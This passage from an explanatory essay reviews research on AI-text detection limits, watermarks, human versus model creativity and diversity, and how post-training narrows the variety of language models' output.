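These are cosine distances, which run from 0 for lists of numbers that point in the same direction to 2 for lists that point in opposite directions. A distance of 1.60 is surprisingly large for two passages of ordinary prose. The network that produced the lists was trained with a loss that pushes groups apart, so the training probably created much of the gap.

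The altered texts come from another collection, which includes paraphrases, misspellings and other changes meant to fool detectors. In this collection, two human texts are further apart on average than a human text and a machine text. This supports the claim that human writing doesn't form one compact group, but it also makes it harder to describe human and machine writing as two separate kinds.

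### Many authors and few models

Some of the contrast must come from pooling many authors and comparing them with a small number of models. Suppose a model's average sentence length varies from text to text with a standard deviation of 1 word, and the same is true of every human author. If the authors' own averages differ with a standard deviation of 2 words, the pooled human texts have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2 words. Human writing then looks more than twice as varied as the model's, although no single author varies more than the model.

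Many of the 27 models belong to the same families and learned from overlapping web text, so they aren't 27 independent sources. Zeng and colleagues report distances that compare the human pool with the machine pool, which can't show whether a typical author is more varied than a typical model. Differences in subject matter are a less likely explanation for the detector's success, because the AUROC was still between 97.1% and 99.5% when the team trained and tested the detector within single domains.

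Researchers can also easily tell one model's text from another's, and they don't take this to mean that the models differ in kind. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a classifier that identifies which model wrote a text with very high accuracy, and does much better than chance even from the first few tokens. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) finds it fairly straightforward to separate human from machine text and to identify the model responsible.

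### What a detector's score can prove

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit that applies to every possible detector. It depends on the total variation distance (TV), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of texts. If TV is 0.2, no feature of any sort can be more than 20 percentage points more common in machine text than in human text. A detector that wrongly flags 10% of human texts can therefore catch at most 30% of machine texts. Averaging this ceiling over all possible rates of false alarms gives

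AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For a TV of 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02, or 0.68. Conversely, an AUROC of 98.3% requires a TV of at least about 0.82, so the two kinds of text in Zeng and colleagues' collection must have been very different.

Sadasivan and colleagues expected detection to get harder as models got better at imitating people. In their estimates, text from larger versions of GPT-2, an old model, was closer to human text than text from smaller ones. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) responds that a detector often has more than one short text to examine. As the number of independent samples from the same source grows, the total variation distance between the two sets of samples approaches 1 exponentially fast, however small the original difference.

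For example, suppose a phrase appears in 60% of a model's posts and 40% of people's. One post is weak evidence, and a detector that looks only for this phrase has an AUROC of 0.6. But 100 posts from one account will contain the phrase about 60 times if the model wrote them all and about 40 times if people did. These counts usually vary by only about five by chance, so the AUROC for whole accounts is above 0.99. A teacher with a single short essay can't combine evidence from many texts in this way.

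A high score shows that two distributions differ, and the same mathematics applies to any pair of distributions. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that one of them could be a single person's writing. A program with enough pages by two novelists could probably learn to tell them apart by their style.

Watermarks are an even clearer example. To add one, a developer can secretly divide the vocabulary into two lists and make the model slightly favour words from one of them. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) explains that this deliberately adds a difference between the machine and human distributions. Detection may become nearly perfect even though readers notice nothing, but it would be strange to say that the watermark had made the text a different kind of expression.

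### Drawing from an abstract shape

People can judge the quality of a work, which detectors don't measure. In *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity*, Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge drawings. To collect human drawings, they showed 12 abstract shapes to 27 visual artists and 26 non-artists. These participants looked at each shape for 45 seconds, listed the images it brought to mind, then chose one and had up to two minutes to draw it.

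The team made the machine's drawings with Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator from 2023, which they fine-tuned on the participants' drawings. The model received the same shapes and a text prompt. In one condition, the prompt was just "Children monochromatic drawing". In the other, the team inserted a participant's idea into the prompt, such as "whale" or "bridge".

They then had 255 people rate 1,000 of the drawings on five qualities, including originality and vividness, without telling them who or what had made each one. The artists had the highest combined score. The non-artists scored 0.42 below them, the images made with a human idea 0.51 below, and the images made without one 0.97 below. The gap between the non-artists and the images made with a human idea could easily be chance (p = 0.198), although the raters preferred the non-artists' drawings on originality, aesthetics and how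 curious the drawing made them. Adding a word or two to the prompt closed more than four-fifths of the gap between the images made without a human idea and the non-artists' drawings.

Rondini and colleagues suggest that current models work on "closed-world formalisms" and need a person's prompt to connect them with the real world. Their experiment didn't test this explanation. The bare prompt asked for a child's drawing and didn't tell the model to interpret the shape, whereas the participants came up with several ideas and picked one. The researchers could have asked a language model to suggest an idea for each shape and given that idea to the image generator. If the ratings had risen as much as with human guidance, this would have shown that the image generator needed an idea, but not necessarily one from a person.

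The study also tested only one image model. Maltese, Pelletier and Guichardaz (2024), in *Can AI Enhance its Creativity to Beat Humans?*, found nearly the opposite with GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E. Their 199 raters judged texts built from a list of compulsory words, unusual uses for everyday objects, and drawings of an alien animal. The machines did better than people on all three tasks and almost all criteria, and their performance depended heavily on the prompts. Because the results vary so much with the model and the prompt, neither ranking can establish a permanent limit.

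### How much of human variety do models reach?

A model might produce work as good as a typical person's and still produce much the same work every time. In *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), Wenger and Kenett compared many language models' answers on standard creativity tests with those of many people. The models did well individually, but their answers as a group varied much less than people's, even after the researchers allowed for differences in the answers' structure. Wenger and Kenett caution that a few tests can't show that models are always so uniform.

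*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) measures how much of the range of human answers a model covers. It represents the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers, and counts a human answer as covered if at least one of the model's answers is within a set distance of it. Suppose four people each suggest a use for a rope: lassoing cattle, lassoing cows, making a swing and wearing it as a belt. A model that suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing and using the rope as a lash covers three of the four.

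A second group of people won't cover all of the first group's answers either, so the researchers compared each model with a human sample of equal size. They tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on uses for a rope, lists of ten unrelated words, and short Harry Potter stories. The table gives the average coverage:

| Task | Models, temperature 0.3 | Models, temperature 1.0 | Second human sample |
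|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 20.8% | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| Unrelated words | 22.0% | 55.2% | 89.4% |
| Harry Potter stories | 39.9% | 53.4% | 88.5% |

The temperature setting controls how strongly a model favours its most likely tokens. The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax. If two tokens have logits of 2 and 1, the first gets a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1.0 and about 97% at 0.3. Raising the temperature more than doubled coverage on two of the three tasks, without changing the models' weights or training data.

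Higher temperatures can also produce nonsense, so Yang and colleagues checked how many of the models' answers were close to at least one human answer. At a temperature of 1.0, 92% to 97% were, compared with 90% to 93% of the answers in the second human sample. The models' answers were therefore still closer to common human answers than people's own answers are, which suggests there was room for more variety.

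The models covered typical human responses fairly well but fell further behind the second human sample on responses that few other people gave, which accounted for much of the shortfall. The Harry Potter passages that one model missed were more likely to contain sentence fragments and characters from outside the books, while those it covered had more familiar names, places and dialogue. When the output of several models was combined, each additional model improved coverage by less, and the combined output didn't reach the human level.

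The comparison is again between many people and a few models. Each model received the same short request for a Harry Potter story, repeated until it had produced 2,000 acceptable ones. The human passages came from a fan-fiction website, where people had chosen their own plots and were writing for other fans. These passages were also excerpts, while the models wrote complete stories, and that difference may explain some of the fragments. If one person wrote 2,000 stories in response to the same request, they might not cover the range of writing on the website very well either. The result still matters for culture because millions of people send similar requests to the same few models.

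### Are models becoming more alike?

In 2025 Jiang and colleagues reported that different language models give very similar answers to open-ended questions, and called this the "Artificial Hivemind". *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reexamined their evidence and contradicted its best-known example, that models' metaphors about time fell into just two groups. The original study had also compared answers to the same question with answers to unrelated questions. But two answers about time will resemble each other more than an answer about time resembles one about cooking, whoever writes them. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence fails to establish the hivemind, not that the hivemind is a myth.

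Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, used a more demanding comparison. They asked 18 models the same questions at least 30 times each, and calculated

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

Here D_intra is the average distance between two answers from one model to the same question, D_inter is the distance between answers from two different models to the same question, and D_random is the distance between answers picked at random from all questions and models. N is 1 if answers from different models are as close together as answers from the same model, and 0 if they are as far apart as random answers.

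For overall meaning, the three distances were 0.101, 0.176 and 0.895, so N was about 0.91. N was as low as 0.34 for exact wording and only 0.10 for the way models end their answers. The models' answers are therefore similar in meaning but differ in wording. The measure of overall meaning may exaggerate the similarity, because it mostly reflects the topic. Human ratings of how similar two answers were in meaning correlated at 0.42 with this measure and at 0.61 with one that matched individual sentences.

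Whether models are becoming more similar over time depends on the measure. Patel, Crossman and colleagues, in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026), found that the distances in overall meaning between models shrank from 2023 to 2026. Qiu and colleagues found that this distance also fell in five families of open models, by 10% between 2024 and 2026, but rose by 9.6% when they matched individual sentences. Different models grew further apart on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly, while repeated answers from the same model grew closer together on 17 of 22.

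Better prompts can help, though studies disagree about how much. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably made answers more varied. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports that careful prompts made individual ideas more novel, but ideas from different models still clustered around the same themes, mainly digital technology.

### What post-training does to variety

Another likely cause of narrowing is post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. A model trained to predict text has the lowest loss when its probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If 60% of stories end happily, it should give happy endings a 60% probability. But if a model is trained on ratings, and happy endings score 0.80 on average while sad ones score 0.78, it gets the highest average score by always writing happy endings. Developers usually limit how far the model can move from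 its earlier behaviour, which slows the narrowing but doesn't remove the incentive.

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) found an early sign of this in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, using a measure called the Creativity Index. For a given length L, they calculate the share of a text's words that don't belong to any sequence of L or more words found on the web. They add up these shares for a range of lengths. A text made entirely of common phrases scores low. Professional writers and historical figures scored 66.2% higher on average than models such as ChatGPT and Llama 2. Training on human feedback lowered the models' index by 30.1%, but by only 8.9% when close paraphrases also counted as matches, so it affected wording more than content.

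Those models are now old, and people differ a lot on this index too. In fiction, people scored 52.2% higher than the models, while *The Hunger Games* scored 35.4% higher than *Twilight*. Lu and colleagues also found no significant difference from asking for creativity in the prompt or using a looser top-p setting. This doesn't contradict the later results on prompting and temperature, because the index measures how much each text overlaps with the web, not how much a model's answers differ from one another.

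Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), examined 13 versions of OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish its data and intermediate stages. Two lines of the model went through the same sequence of training methods with different data, and one line's outputs ended up more varied than the other's. The loss of variety was in the weights and did not come from the step-by-step format of the answers, so a user can't restore the variety by switching off the written reasoning. A developer may be able to preserve more of it by choosing other data.

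Qiu and colleagues followed the open models OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 through similar stages of training. The distance in overall meaning between the two fell from 0.252 after training on example answers to 0.172 after training on preferences and 0.164 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. But their formatting, such as the use of headings, became less alike.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) argues that sameness is a structural consequence of how developers design and train models. It points to shared web data, similar architectures, the common goal of predicting the next token, and overlapping post-training methods. This plausibly explains why models from rival companies resemble each other. But the sameness depends on developers' choices, so it isn't a difference in kind between human and machine work. Nobody has yet shown that changing those choices would make a model's output as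 varied as that of a large group of people.

### Which version readers prefer

Further training can also move a model's writing away from its usual style. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, asked writers with postgraduate training to imitate the styles of 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. They gave the same task to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and to AI they had fine-tuned on individual authors' books. Readers compared the passages in pairs without knowing who had written them. Readers with postgraduate training in writing preferred the fine-tuned AI's passages to the human writers', and college-educated general readers did so by a wider margin.

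The passages were short and each imitated a person's existing style, so the result doesn't show that a model can invent a style or sustain one through a novel. However, it bears directly on whether machine text has a permanent signature, because fine-tuning almost removed whatever AI detectors had been recognising. The detectors flagged 97% of the passages from models that had only received instructions and examples in a prompt, but only 3% of those produced after fine-tuning.
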